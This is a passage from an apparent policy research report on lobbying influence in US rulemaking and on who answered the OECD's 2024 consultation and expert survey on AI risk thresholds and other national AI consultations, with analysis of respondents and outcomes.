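The "Do Not Call" rule against unwanted telemarketing is an exception. Officials at the Federal Trade Commission had expected the industry's allies in Congress to block it. Thousands of people wrote in to support the rule, and officials told Judge-Lord that this had "scared off" the opposition. Public support helped keep the proposal alive, an effect that is easy to miss when looking only for changes in the text.

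The SEC rules drew an even more lopsided response. Du and colleagues set aside more than 400,000 form letters, of which 98% favoured shareholders. The changes they counted still favoured management by about two to one.

### What happens outside the comment file

All of these methods compare the final rule with a published proposal, so they miss changes made before the proposal came out. Suppose an agency's staff want to limit a solvent in factory air to 20 parts per million, while the firms that use it want 100. The firms meet the staff several times before the agency publishes its proposal, which sets the limit at 60. They then send detailed comments, and the final limit is 65. The firms have moved the limit by 45 parts per million, but comparing the proposal with the final rule shows only the last 5, a ninth of the total.

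The error can also run the other way. In the table, a higher limit is better for the firms.

| What happened | Staff wanted | Proposal | Final rule | Firms' apparent gain | Firms' real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms lobby before the proposal, then comment | 20 | 60 | 65 | 5 | 45 |
| Firms lobby before the proposal, then residents comment | 20 | 60 | 55 | −5 | 35 |
| Staff propose a stricter limit than they want, then relax it | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

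In the second case, a researcher would record a victory for the residents, although the limit is nearly three times what the staff wanted. In the third, the firms seem to have won 10 points but had no effect. Nobody can distinguish these cases using only the two published documents. Doing so requires an early draft, an internal memo or an official willing to talk. Even if the firms did gain, their influence wasn't necessarily improper. They might have moved the limit to 60 by showing that no available instrument could reliably detect 20.

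White House review can also change a rule after it is proposed. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews many important rules twice, as draft proposals and again as draft final rules, and lobbyists can meet its staff during both reviews. Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee used plagiarism-detection software to compare the drafts that agencies sent to OIRA for final review with the versions that came out.

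The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* summarises their results. Rules changed more when more groups lobbied OIRA. A change became more likely when only business lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. In an earlier count, the centre, which campaigns for stronger regulation, found that 65% of participants in OIRA meetings represented regulated industries and 12% represented public interest groups. Anyone studying only the comment file might credit a company's letter with a change that its lobbyists obtained at the White House months later.

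Regulators' own meetings can be just as one-sided. While writing the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks from trading on their own account, agencies met financial institutions 351 times, trade associations 33 times and law firms representing industry 35 times, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. These made up 93% of the meetings, leaving about 31 with everyone else. Many people who try to influence regulators never appear in lobbying records. *Lawyers as Lobbyists* estimates that unregistered advocates working on the Dodd-Frank rules may have outnumbered registered lobbyists by more than three to two.

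Some of the biggest lobbying victories leave no final rule to study because the agency abandons its proposal. Judge-Lord and Du's team would both miss such cases because their method requires finished rules. Alex Acs and Cary Coglianese have examined withdrawn proposals, and Carpenter and colleagues cite their 2023 work as evidence that lobbying often gives officials political information, such as how strong an opponent is, as well as technical facts. An agency that expects a hard fight may drop a rule without being persuaded that it was wrong.

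Rachel Augustine Potter, a political scientist who once reviewed rules at OIRA, found that agencies write longer and less readable proposals when they expect scrutiny from hostile groups and the courts. She also argues that they consult more widely when they think the responses will strengthen their case. The number of critical comments on a rule therefore depends partly on how much criticism the agency wanted.

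### When business loses

In 2015 the US Department of Transportation issued new safety standards for trains carrying flammable liquids, including crude oil. Its Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) wrote the rule. *Hazardous Materials* (PHMSA, 2015) sets it out.

In *Failure to Capture*, Scheffler (2020) studied how the Tank Car Rule was made and concluded that businesses have nothing close to systematic control over federal rulemaking. Scheffler also argues that earlier research reveals little about how far companies get the outcomes they want.

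That criticism has some merit, because neither figure measures how much the changes weakened the rule. Fourteen extra words per legal citation, or one extra favourable change for every three letters, could amount to a much weaker rule or to a few harmless adjustments.

The appeals against the rule fit Scheffler's view that companies had not simply dictated it, since companies that had got everything they wanted would have had no reason to appeal. PHMSA (2015) received six appeals and had to answer five, including ones from the main trade associations of the railway, chemical and fuel industries.

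The rule disappointed the companies it regulates, but the proposal's supporters did not win either. Judge-Lord's team hand-coded the same rule, which drew about 335,000 comments. The published extract from their data includes three supporters: the AFL-CIO, the city of Skokie in Illinois and a mass campaign by the activist group Credo Action. All three scored −2, the lowest possible mark, meaning that the rule moved away from what they wanted.

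The result also depends on when the researcher stops looking. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rail Regs In Crosshairs After Emergency Brakes Rule Repeal* reports that regulators later repealed a requirement for some of these trains to have expensive electronically controlled brakes. The agency had concluded that the evidence of a safety benefit was too weak. A researcher who stopped looking in 2015 would have counted the requirement as a defeat for the railways and missed their victory a few years later.

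One case study cannot show how often business loses, but broader evidence also suggests that business is far from unbeatable. Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) reports that when policy historians credit interest groups with major changes in US policy, they often name advocacy groups rather than business associations, which are far more numerous. However, historians may overlook less visible changes, such as a trade association quietly altering a definition.

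European researchers have found less of a business advantage. Heike Klüver used text analysis to compare the positions of about 2,700 interest groups with the outcomes of 56 European Commission proposals. A group's success depended less on whether it represented business than on the size and economic weight of the whole coalition on its side, and on the information that coalition supplied. A small charity could therefore do well when a large industry wanted the same outcome.

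In a 2015 study of 70 legislative proposals that the European Commission made between 2008 and 2010, Andreas Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall found that business was less successful than citizen groups. They argue that this was because the Commission and the European Parliament often wanted more regulation in this period, as citizen groups did, which left business defending the existing rules. Business did better on proposals that caused little conflict.

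This finding shows whether groups got the outcomes they wanted, not whether they influenced those outcomes. Citizen groups may have got what they wanted mainly because the Commission already agreed with them, and business lobbying may still have weakened the final laws.

### What carries over to AI thresholds

Expertise probably gives commenters an advantage in AI consultations too, because developers hold many of the test results a regulator would need. Carpenter and colleagues suggest helping poorer organisations pay for legal and technical expertise. This would be worth trying if agencies do respond to expertise, but it would achieve less if Du's team is right that they respond mainly to who the commenter is.

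Their other explanation, the fear of lawsuits, applies only where a consultation leads to a binding rule that a court can strike down. Many consultations on AI are only requests for information. Developers gain less from threatening to sue over these, and researchers lack the documents they would need to measure any commenter's success.

The debit card case is a reason not to treat AI developers as a single interest. A small company might welcome a compute threshold that exempts it, or it might fear that customers will come to expect the same expensive tests from every company, exempt or not. Counting both kinds of company as "industry" would hide which of them got the rule they wanted.

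Public attention could reduce developers' influence, since European companies did worse on contentious proposals and American interest groups had less influence when Congress was watching. But people may pay attention to whether AI should have limits at all and ignore how an assessor should measure a model's capabilities. A developer could then lose the public argument over limits and still get the rule it wanted by prevailing on how capabilities are measured.

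None of these researchers separated comments that changed an agency's estimate of a risk from comments that changed how much risk it would accept. Either kind could have moved the solvent limit from 60 to 65, but only the second kind would be evidence of risk tolerance.

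## Who answered the OECD's consultation on AI risk thresholds?

In the summer of 2024, the OECD consulted the public on AI thresholds. No binding rule followed, so nobody can compare a draft with a final text to see whose comments prevailed. But Schuett and colleagues analysed the replies and published a list of respondents, along with the results of a parallel survey of experts. Few of the respondents with a known employer worked for AI developers. Many more were researchers who already worked on AI risk, some of whom had also advised the people running the study.

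### An open invitation

The consultation opened on 26 July with a deadline of 10 September, which the OECD later extended to 1 October. *Public consultation on AI risk thresholds* (2024), the OECD's web page, invited "all interested parties" to answer six open questions. The OECD asked which publications respondents had found useful, whether compute thresholds were appropriate, and whether other types of threshold would be valuable. It also asked how to set thresholds and measure systems against them, what to require of systems that exceed them, and what else it should keep in mind. It did not ask how much risk people would accept or what they would want in return.

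To reply, people had to log in through Google, Microsoft, Apple or the comment service Disqus, which is a small hurdle. The way the OECD publicized the consultation probably did more to limit who took part. It announced the consultation on its AI policy blog and promoted it by email and on LinkedIn, so people who did not already follow AI policy had little chance of hearing about it.

The consultation drew 45 participants, close to the average number of comments on the EPA's toxic air pollution rules and far below the 6,400 replies to the European Commission's consultation on chemicals.

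### The people on the list

Schuett and colleagues count 45 participants, but their list has 47 entries. Part of the difference may come from Brian Scarpelli and Kedharnath Sankararaman, who have separate entries but signed the same letter for a trade association. The list also has two anonymous entries, while the text mentions only one anonymous respondent.

The list does not include employers, but the survey's own list of participants and other documents identify them for 14 of the entries. For example, Melissa Hopkins gave a Johns Hopkins address in *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* (Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues, 2024), and the *Our team* page of the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA) lists Anna Katariina Wisakanto as a researcher. These documents date from different years, and respondents did not necessarily speak for their employers.

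| Affiliation | Entries | Who |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 2 | Francesca Rossi (IBM), Sara Hooker (Cohere) |
| Trade associations | 2 | Brian Scarpelli and Kedharnath Sankararaman (The App Association) |
| Universities | 3 | Yoshua Bengio (Montreal), Melissa Hopkins (Johns Hopkins), Peter Slattery (MIT) |
| Research and policy groups | 6 | Eva Behrens (International Center for Future Generations), Tom David (PRISM), Lennart Heim (RAND), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (CeSIA), Anna Katariina Wisakanto (CARMA), Tereza Zoumpalova (The Future Society) |
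| Advocacy organisations | 1 | Center for AI and Digital Policy |
| Full name, employer not checked | 28 | |
| No usable name | 5 | Two anonymous entries, two first names and "Herp Derpingson" |

Some of the 28 people with unchecked employers may work for developers, governments or safety organisations, and others may be members of the public with no professional interest in AI. Based on the list alone, developers could in principle account for anything from 2 to 35 of the 47 entries. None of the 14 identified entries belongs to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

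Some respondents answer consultations professionally. One is the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), the only organisation listed under its own name. Its *Statement to the UN General Assembly on AI Governance* (2025) records four submissions to Indian, Californian and US federal bodies within two weeks in early 2025.

### What the respondents wrote

Schuett and colleagues quote from the replies without naming the writers, so readers cannot tell who took which position. The App Association, which describes its members as small technology companies, published its letter on its own website. In the very short letter, *Comments to the OECD's public consultation on AI risk thresholds*, it urges the OECD to align with the association's own AI principles and with its framework for dividing responsibility for healthcare AI among developers, distributors and users. The letter does not propose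 a threshold.

Other respondents had set out conflicting views in separate publications. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that compute is currently the most suitable measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve further scrutiny. Sara Hooker, who headed Cohere's research arm, was much more critical in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (July 2024). *The Limits of Thresholds*, a Cohere For AI policy primer based on her essay, suggests that governments consider thresholds that change over time or alternatives to compute.

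Eva Behrens was more concerned with who should decide how much risk is acceptable. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compare AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In those industries, government agencies commonly make that decision, and companies have to show that their products are safe enough. Behrens and Özcan write that AI companies mostly govern themselves.

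The replies to the OECD were similarly divided on compute thresholds. Two policy analysts sorted them by theme and counted how many participants made each point:

| Point about compute thresholds | Participants |
|---|---|
| They should complement other types of threshold | 26 |
| Compute is an imperfect proxy for risk | 25 |
| Compute stands in for capabilities, so it allows an early check | 19 |
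| They can quickly become outdated | 14 |
| Strong opposition to using them | 4 |
| They are sufficient alone | 3 |

Many participants evidently made points on both sides, and the most common position was a compromise. When asked about other types of threshold, 19 participants suggested capability thresholds, 14 suggested thresholds based on where and how widely a system is used, and 13 suggested risk thresholds. One respondent objected to risk thresholds because "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". For systems over a threshold, 15 wanted continuous monitoring, 13 wanted rules on accountability and liability, and 5 wanted third-party evaluation through licensing or certification.

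Eight participants recommended public consultation as a way to set thresholds, and 12 recommended expert assessment. These small counts are hard to interpret because the questions were open. The 37 participants who did not mention public consultation did not necessarily oppose it, as they may not have thought to bring it up. The published results contain no figure for how much risk anyone would accept.

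### The expert survey

The OECD and its partners ran their survey from mid-September to mid-October 2024 and extended the deadline three times. Of the 379 people they invited, 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts. The other 111 were AI researchers outside the network, with a median of 2,250 citations. Of those invited, 166 (43.8%) took part and 116 finished the survey.

The participants came from a fairly even mix of sectors: 25.9% from academia, 24.1% from the public sector, 21.6% from the private sector and 20.7% from civil society. Many open procedures attract a far less balanced group. Industry, for example, sent 81% of comments on the EPA's air pollution rules. The OECD group was more balanced partly because the organisers chose whom to invite. It was less balanced geographically, with about three-fifths of participants coming from the United States (31.0%), the United Kingdom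 (16.4%) and France (13.8%).

Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Five of these were about who should set thresholds.

| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
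| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The experts rejected leaving the decision to companies more firmly than any other statement in the survey. They also agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that companies may downplay risks to stay below a threshold (1.44). The statement on conflicts of interest is easy to agree with, since it is only about whether anyone's conflicts *can* have an influence. An expert worried about academics who depend on company funding could have given it the same score as one worried about the companies.

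Participants also rated six groups as sources of input. Academic and research institutions scored highest (1.43), followed by civil society (1.28), intergovernmental organisations (1.19), AI companies (1.12), the people most affected by the risks (1.04) and the general public (0.66). On average, the experts supported consulting companies, and did so more strongly than they supported consulting the public.

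Some participants said that the public and the people most affected often lack the technical knowledge to contribute much. This is a reasonable objection to asking them how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, but a weaker one to asking them how much danger to accept in exchange for new medicines, because expertise in machine learning doesn't settle that question.

The experts gave similarly lukewarm support to three ways of setting risk thresholds: expert opinion (0.63), existing limits in other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral (−0.02) about using the risks people seem to accept in everyday activities such as driving. There is good reason to doubt that method, because a driver controls the car and benefits from the journey, while someone harmed by an AI-assisted attack may have had neither control nor benefit. But the survey had no statement about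 asking people directly how much risk they would accept.

Support also fell as the consequences became stricter. Participants strongly agreed that a company whose system exceeds a risk threshold should examine it further before deploying it (1.49). They agreed less strongly that companies should have to disclose publicly that they had exceeded a threshold (0.81). Responses averaged exactly zero on a statement that risk thresholds should not form part of a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment, because current risk estimates are unreliable.

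### Where the private sector differed

Schuett and colleagues compared participants from the private sector with everyone else and reported five statements on which the two groups clearly differed.

| Statement | Private sector | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny | −0.17 | 0.79 |
| Open models, whose weights are broadly available, should have separate thresholds | −0.42 | 0.52 |
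| Companies should notify an independent public body when they exceed capability thresholds | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| The limitations of model evaluations make it hard to set and apply capability thresholds | 0.67 | 1.46 |
| Capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds | −0.08 | 0.70 |

Private-sector participants and the others differed most on compute thresholds. Private-sector participants were close to neutral on average but leaned against using them even as a first filter, while the others leaned in favour. Both groups agreed with notifying a public body, though the private sector agreed less strongly.

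Commercial interest could explain all five gaps. A compute threshold is hard for a developer to dispute, and a duty to notify an outside body would make it harder to handle a problem privately. A developer that writes its own capability thresholds also gains if people trust model evaluations and do not demand an explicit limit on risk. But private-sector participants may also have known more about how quickly training methods improve, or about evaluations their companies had not published, and the averages fit either explanation.

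"Private sector" is also much broader than "AI developer". The survey participants who agreed to be named include employees of Microsoft, Google and IBM, but also of the consultancy PwC. About two-thirds of participants did not agree, so it is unclear how many private-sector answers came from developers.

These averages seem to be based on very few people. The published percentages imply that about 25 of the 116 people who finished the survey worked in the private sector. Yet the five private-sector averages are all exact multiples of 1/12, and the averages for everyone else are all exact multiples of 1/33. Schuett and colleagues may therefore have compared just 12 people with 33, although multiples of those group sizes would also fit.

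The published confidence interval for the gap of −0.955 on compute thresholds also appears to contain a misprint. It runs from −0.148 to −0.43, which does not include −0.955. A lower limit of −1.48 would put the gap exactly in the middle of the interval, so someone probably misplaced a decimal point. If so, the true gap could plausibly be anything from a mild difference in emphasis (about 0.4 points) to a serious disagreement (about 1.5 points).

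Schuett and colleagues describe their results as "suggestive rather than authoritative" and mention the small sample, the imbalance between private and other sectors, and the possibility that participants understood terms differently. The two groups' averages are a hint that companies resist compute thresholds more than others do, but they are too limited to show how much more.

### Who framed the questions

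The OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, the blog post that launched the consultation, says that it is difficult to determine which systems pose significant risks and that "Risk thresholds can help." It also reports criticisms, including that existing compute thresholds are somewhat arbitrary and that companies' voluntary commitments are not enforceable. Most of the six questions nevertheless assume that somebody will set thresholds. Some respondents said thresholds were the wrong tool, but they had to raise the point themselves.

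The survey gave opponents of thresholds less opportunity to express their view. None of its 98 statements addressed whether thresholds were appropriate, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this may have implied that they were desirable. The statement with the highest average score (1.56) was that thresholds should be verifiable by external actors. That score is poor evidence of support for thresholds, because someone who opposes them altogether could still strongly agree that any threshold a government adopts should be open to checking.

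Four participants objected that the fixed answers restricted people who disagreed with the survey's assumptions. Others pointed out that the statements focused on individual models and neglected larger systems or interactions between several AI systems. The survey did have boxes for written comments, which Schuett and colleagues analysed together with the consultation replies.

The people behind these questions were also prominent in the small research literature on AI thresholds. Researchers from partner organisations wrote two policy papers as part of the project, one on compute by Heim and Koessler and one on risk thresholds by Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung. When the consultation asked for useful publications, participants most often named the risk thresholds paper (11 times), the compute paper (8) and Hooker's essay (7). Heim and Hooker also responded to the consultation,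 and Schuett was the study's lead author.

Francesca Rossi of IBM also had two roles. The OECD launched the consultation on behalf of the three co-chairs of its Expert Group on AI Futures: Rossi, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the German official Michael Schönstein. Rossi is also on the list of respondents, so a developer's employee had a role in both convening the consultation and answering it, though she shared the convening role with an academic and a government official. The published results don't show what Rossi wrote or whether it made any difference.

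Heim, Bengio and Segerie all answered the consultation, took the survey and are thanked in the paper for feedback or other support. Schuett and colleagues write that three people took part in both the survey and the consultation, but the two published lists have four names in common: Heim, Bengio, Segerie and Tom David. The overlap may be larger, because most survey participants remained anonymous.

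### Did developers or a circle of experts dominate?

Developers seem to have been a minority of respondents. Of the 14 identified entries, 2 came from people who worked for a developer, or 4 if the trade association is counted with developers. The private sector as a whole supplied about a fifth of the survey participants. The answers showed strong support for outside verification and strong opposition to letting companies decide alone, which is far from what a developer hoping to keep control of its own thresholds would want.

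Developers could still have influenced the exercise without sending many replies. Several had already published frameworks with capability thresholds, which shaped what everyone else was discussing. Behrens's employer, the International Center for Future Generations, had observed that governments usually set the limits in other industries, but its *AI risk thresholds* still treated the developers' promised frameworks as "a starting point" for international work.

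Developers also had other ways to make their case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, argued in its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that compute thresholds are "at best used as an initial filter". Most consultation participants who discussed compute thresholds had likewise opposed using them in isolation. But Heim and Koessler had also recommended using compute mainly to find models for closer scrutiny. Developers got much of what they wanted on this point, but there is no sign that they caused the result.

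A small circle of experts better explains how the exercise turned out. Its members wrote the background papers, advised on the study and made up most of the identified respondents. The publicity was likely to reach people who already followed the subject. The consultation was supposed to gather views that the expert survey might have missed, but 10 of the 14 identified entries belong to universities, research and policy groups, or a specialist advocacy organisation.

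However, the circle did not impose a single opinion. Heim and Hooker disagreed about compute, as did the wider group of respondents. Only a quarter of participants named the most popular paper, which Schuett had co-written. Twenty-eight respondents remain unchecked, so there may have been more outsiders than the recognisable names suggest. The experts probably influenced which questions people discussed more than the answers they gave.

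This differs from an industry capturing the process and writing its own rules, because most of these researchers do not stand to save money from a weaker threshold. A consultation on a technical subject also needs people who understand it. Still, their careers and interests can affect which problems seem most important to them. Someone who has spent years studying how AI might help to make a biological weapon may be more willing to include that harm in a threshold than job losses or discrimination.

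### What the OECD did with the results

When the OECD launched the consultation, it promised only that the results would inform further research and products to help policymakers and industry. It presented preliminary results to its Expert Group on AI Futures on 14 November 2024, about six weeks after the consultation closed.

The survey had left out the question of when thresholds are appropriate, if at all. Some of the group's members wanted more thought given to it, according to the OECD (2024) summary of the meeting. They compared thresholds to speed limits, which make sense if risk rises substantially once speed passes a certain value. A threshold may be less suitable where risk increases gradually or depends mainly on how people use a system. Some members also wanted to keep the question of how much risk to tolerate separate from estimates of how large a risk is. The survey and consultation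 had collected many opinions about how to measure risk but very few about how much of it to accept.

For its next round of work, the group chose to focus on scenarios for how AI capabilities might develop and how they might affect particular sectors, rather than on thresholds. The OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) later covered the first of these subjects. Two of its authors, Kasumi Sugimoto and Karine Perset, had also worked on the thresholds study.

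On 7 February 2025, the OECD and the UK's AI Safety Institute held a two-hour session on thresholds in Palaiseau, near Paris, as an official side event of the AI Action Summit. Perset presented the survey, and two panels of invited speakers followed. The programme, *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (OECD, 2025), lists nine panellists. Two worked for developers (Google DeepMind and Meta) and one for the Frontier Model Forum. The EU's AI Office, the UK institute and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency had one panellist each. The others were an aerospace engineer and representatives of SaferAI and Humane Intelligence, two organisations that work on AI risk.

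Developers and their industry body had a third of the places on the panels, a much larger share than they had among the identified consultation entries. None of the nine panellists appears on the consultation's list of respondents. People could therefore join this discussion by invitation as well as by answering the open call, and invited speakers addressed officials directly. This access may not have changed anything, because the session was not drafting a rule.

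According to the OECD's account of the session, some of the discussion challenged the developers' approach. Participants noted that developers' frameworks tend to cover the same few dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems acting autonomously. They warned against groupthink and called for regular reviews against a wider range of harms. When some argued that AI was too new for numerical limits like those used in nuclear power, others replied that nuclear power had also been new when people first discussed limits for it. Participants wanted the public to have a continuing role in setting thresholds, but the organisers closed by asking researchers to send their work to a UK government email address.

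Schuett and colleagues published the full results on 29 August 2025, almost 11 months after the consultation closed. The European Commission had already published its code of practice for general-purpose AI, so the paper came too late to inform it. The preliminary findings had reached officials earlier, including Jan Brauner of the EU's AI Office, who spoke on the first panel after Perset's presentation. The paper recommends research into structured stakeholder panels and ways to deal with conflicts of interest, but does not propose a level for any threshold.

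## Who answers broader government consultations on AI, and do governments use the answers?

Most national consultations on AI have drawn far more replies than the OECD's 45. Companies were usually a minority of respondents, and in one large American consultation private individuals sent three-quarters of the replies. Few of these consultations were about thresholds, but they are still useful evidence because several governments published the replies and a later policy to compare them with. Governments seldom explained what they had done with the replies. The clearest record of which requests were granted and which were refused comes from a set of state rules in Colorado.

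### Seven consultations compared

The European Commission consulted on its AI White Paper in 2020, before it proposed the AI Act. In the United States, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked in 2023 how to hold AI systems accountable. In 2024 it asked about open model weights, which are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, published for anyone to download. In 2025 the White House invited ideas for its AI Action Plan.

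*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) sorts the published replies to the open-weights call and to consultations in Australia and Colombia. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) classifies the Action Plan comments. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert working group, gives rough shares for the feedback on its draft. In the table, "business" means companies plus trade associations, and a dash means these works give no figure.

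| Consultation | Submissions | Individuals | Business | Universities and research groups | Non-profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU White Paper on AI, 2020 | 1,216 | – | – | – | – |
| US, AI accountability, 2023 | over 1,450 | – | – | – | – |
| Australia, responsible AI, 2023 | 510 (447 published) | 36% | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| US, open model weights, 2024 | 326 | 74% | 12% | 8% | 5% |
| Colombia, AI roadmap, 2024 | 73 | 1% | 25% | 58% | 4% |
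| US, AI Action Plan, 2025 | 10,068 | – | 3% (technology and venture capital firms only) | – | – |
| California, draft frontier AI report, 2025 | over 60 | – | at least 25% | at least 25% | at least 25% |

Businesses did not send a majority of the responses in any of the three AI consultations with a full breakdown, whereas industry sent 81% of comments on the EPA's air pollution rules. This may be partly because AI has a higher public profile, and partly because none of these consultations proposed a binding rule with a known cost to particular companies.

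Several of these percentages are easy to misread. Australia kept 63 submissions confidential, and if companies had sent all of them, the business share would be 39%. Colombia's form asked people about their sector and expertise, so a university teacher who responded as an interested citizen probably counts as academia. The Action Plan figure is the most misleading, because the 9,318 comments that Carvão and colleagues put under "civil society" include those from private individuals, every trade association, and companies such as PepsiCo and JPMorgan whose main business is not technology. The true business share must be higher than 3%, and the rest can't be read as support from civil society.

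### Commenters and the public

Aaronson and Moreno criticise all three governments because less than 1% of the population replied. This is a weak test because a good opinion poll also reaches far less than 1% of a large country. It matters more that the people who comment are self-selected.

The open-weights call shows how far this can skew the result. *Talking to a Brick Wall* (Aaronson, 2025) reports that most commenters, and individuals especially, supported open models. But it also cites a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people, in which 23% supported open-sourcing powerful AI models, 47% opposed it and 30% did not know. The poll's wording may have raised the opposition, because it mentioned that bad actors could use such models to build biological weapons. However, the wording also included the case for openness, and the gap is large. An official who used the comments to judge how much risk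 Americans would accept from open models could easily have got the answer backwards.

For the same reason, Carvão and colleagues go too far when they call the Action Plan comments a "representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI". Ten thousand self-selected comments can show which arguments people are making, but not how many Americans agree with them.

The way governments ran the consultations probably narrowed the range of respondents further. NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, announced the open-weights call in a speech at a Washington think tank and promoted it at a second one six days before the call closed. The notice contained 52 questions. Most people answered one or two, while Databricks, a data and AI company, was among the few that answered them all. Colombia gave people just over a week to respond, and its announcement did not link to the draft under discussion. One respondent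 complained of trouble finding the draft.

Australia made more effort, taking comments for nine weeks and holding eleven roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants. During the consultation, a royal commission reported on "Robodebt", a scheme that had unlawfully used automated calculations to demand repayments from people on welfare. Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have made Australians more willing to comment on AI.

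Both studies conclude that the American respondents were mostly insiders or people with a direct stake. This is hard to check because 81 of the 241 individuals who answered the open-weights call were anonymous, and some of those described themselves only as an artist or a high school teacher. An artist has a stake in AI but is not an insider in the way a lobbyist is.

### What they asked for

Companies and individuals wanted broadly similar things on open weights. OpenAI argued that open and closed models could safely coexist, but added that keeping its own models closed had let it study and reduce risks it discovered after release. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade body, saw more benefits than added risks in open models. Engine, which speaks for start-ups, wanted rules to depend on how people use AI, not on whether a model is open.

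The Action Plan comments were much more divided. Carvão and colleagues read 45 of them closely and used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to classify all of them by type of author and outlook on AI. They had first compared Gemini with a second model, GPT-4 Turbo, and their labels matched for about 99% of authors and 85% of outlooks. This suggests the classification is consistent, although both models could be wrong in the same way.

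OpenAI, Meta and Google wanted federal law to override state rules on AI. Venture capital firms went further, with True Ventures calling mandatory assessments of algorithms a "gut punch to startups". Microsoft and IBM emphasised public trust more and favoured voluntary standards. Anthropic wanted the government to require safety tests where there was evidence that AI systems posed critical risks to national security. The industry therefore disagreed about whether a dangerous capability should trigger a legal duty.

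Advocacy groups mostly asked for different things than companies did. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights wanted legally enforceable audits for bias, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation wanted agencies to consult the public before buying AI systems. Carvão and colleagues found that companies rarely mentioned discrimination. The advocacy groups were contesting which harms count, the first choice in setting any threshold, while the companies argued mainly about how strict the rules should be and who should write them.

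The model could not assign a valid second outlook to 463 comments, most of which opposed the way AI is developing. These commenters wrote about stolen creative work, lost jobs and damage to the environment, and some wanted development to stop. Carvão and colleagues kept these 463 comments but removed another 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague, including one that read AI "has no place in the future of America".

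Discarding that comment makes sense in a study of policy proposals, but it loses information about risk tolerance, because a person who wants no AI at all has clearly stated a tolerance without proposing a policy. None of the published results separates people who think the risks are large from people who think the benefits don't justify even a small risk.

### What governments did with the answers

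Australia published an interim response five months after its consultation closed. It summarised the submissions and matched some of their concerns to actions. For example, many submissions had asked for specialised oversight, and the government set up a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards and promised to explore a permanent one. The government also replied to particular suggestions, including those of the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and one anonymous individual.

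Aaronson and Moreno still do not rate Australia as responsive, because they saw no real change in policy. This seems a little harsh. An advisory group postpones the hard decisions, and this one ended in September 2024, but readers can at least trace a request to something the government did. They cannot do this for the other two countries in the study.

Colombia published its final roadmap six days after comments closed. The ministry told Moreno that it had incorporated relevant contributions, and it made a similar claim in the roadmap. But Aaronson and Moreno found the structure and content of the draft intact, with no changes marked. The ministry had consulted academics and industry leaders before it wrote the draft, so there may have been little left to decide by the time the public saw it.

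According to Aaronson, NTIA's July 2024 report on open weights barely referred to the comments and did not summarise them. Aaronson found only one sign that the comments had any effect, a passage in Davidson's second speech. Davidson said the agency had already learned to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger that open models add to what closed models and public information already make possible. Davidson did not say who had taught the agency this, or whether officials were already inclined to do so before they asked for comments.

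The report found many benefits in open weights, as most commenters had hoped. Individuals, who made up three-quarters of respondents, got much of what they wanted, but so did most of the companies, and the agency also did its own research. This is preference attainment, but nobody can say whose influence mattered, if anyone's did.

The Action Plan raises a similar problem. The January 2025 order that commissioned it already called for removing barriers to American leadership in AI, so the administration had announced its support for light regulation before it read any comments. The finished plan, published that July, told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding certain funds. This partly met the requests of OpenAI, Meta and Google, which had wanted federal law to override state rules outright.

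California's working group invited feedback on its draft from "a wide range of experts", and its final report summarises the criticisms and explains how the group responded. The report does not attribute the comments, because the feedback form had led people to expect privacy. Outsiders can therefore learn what changed but usually not who asked for it, unless the commenters published their own letters. In the open-weights call, by contrast, anyone could read who had asked for what, but the agency did not explain how it had assessed the requests.

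An acknowledgement from NTIA would not have shown whether the comments had any effect. Love's study of 854 US federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Officials can also use a comment without crediting it, and *DOCKET* (2026), a dataset of comments on US rules, provides evidence that agencies do take up commenters' wording. Aaronson's verdict that the process was "like talking to a brick wall" is well supported as a description of how NTIA treated commenters, but it is weaker as evidence that their comments had no effect.

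### Why a majority of individuals may have little influence

Comments are not votes, so 241 individuals do not automatically outweigh 30 companies. The individuals' influence depends on how officials treat short messages that express a view.

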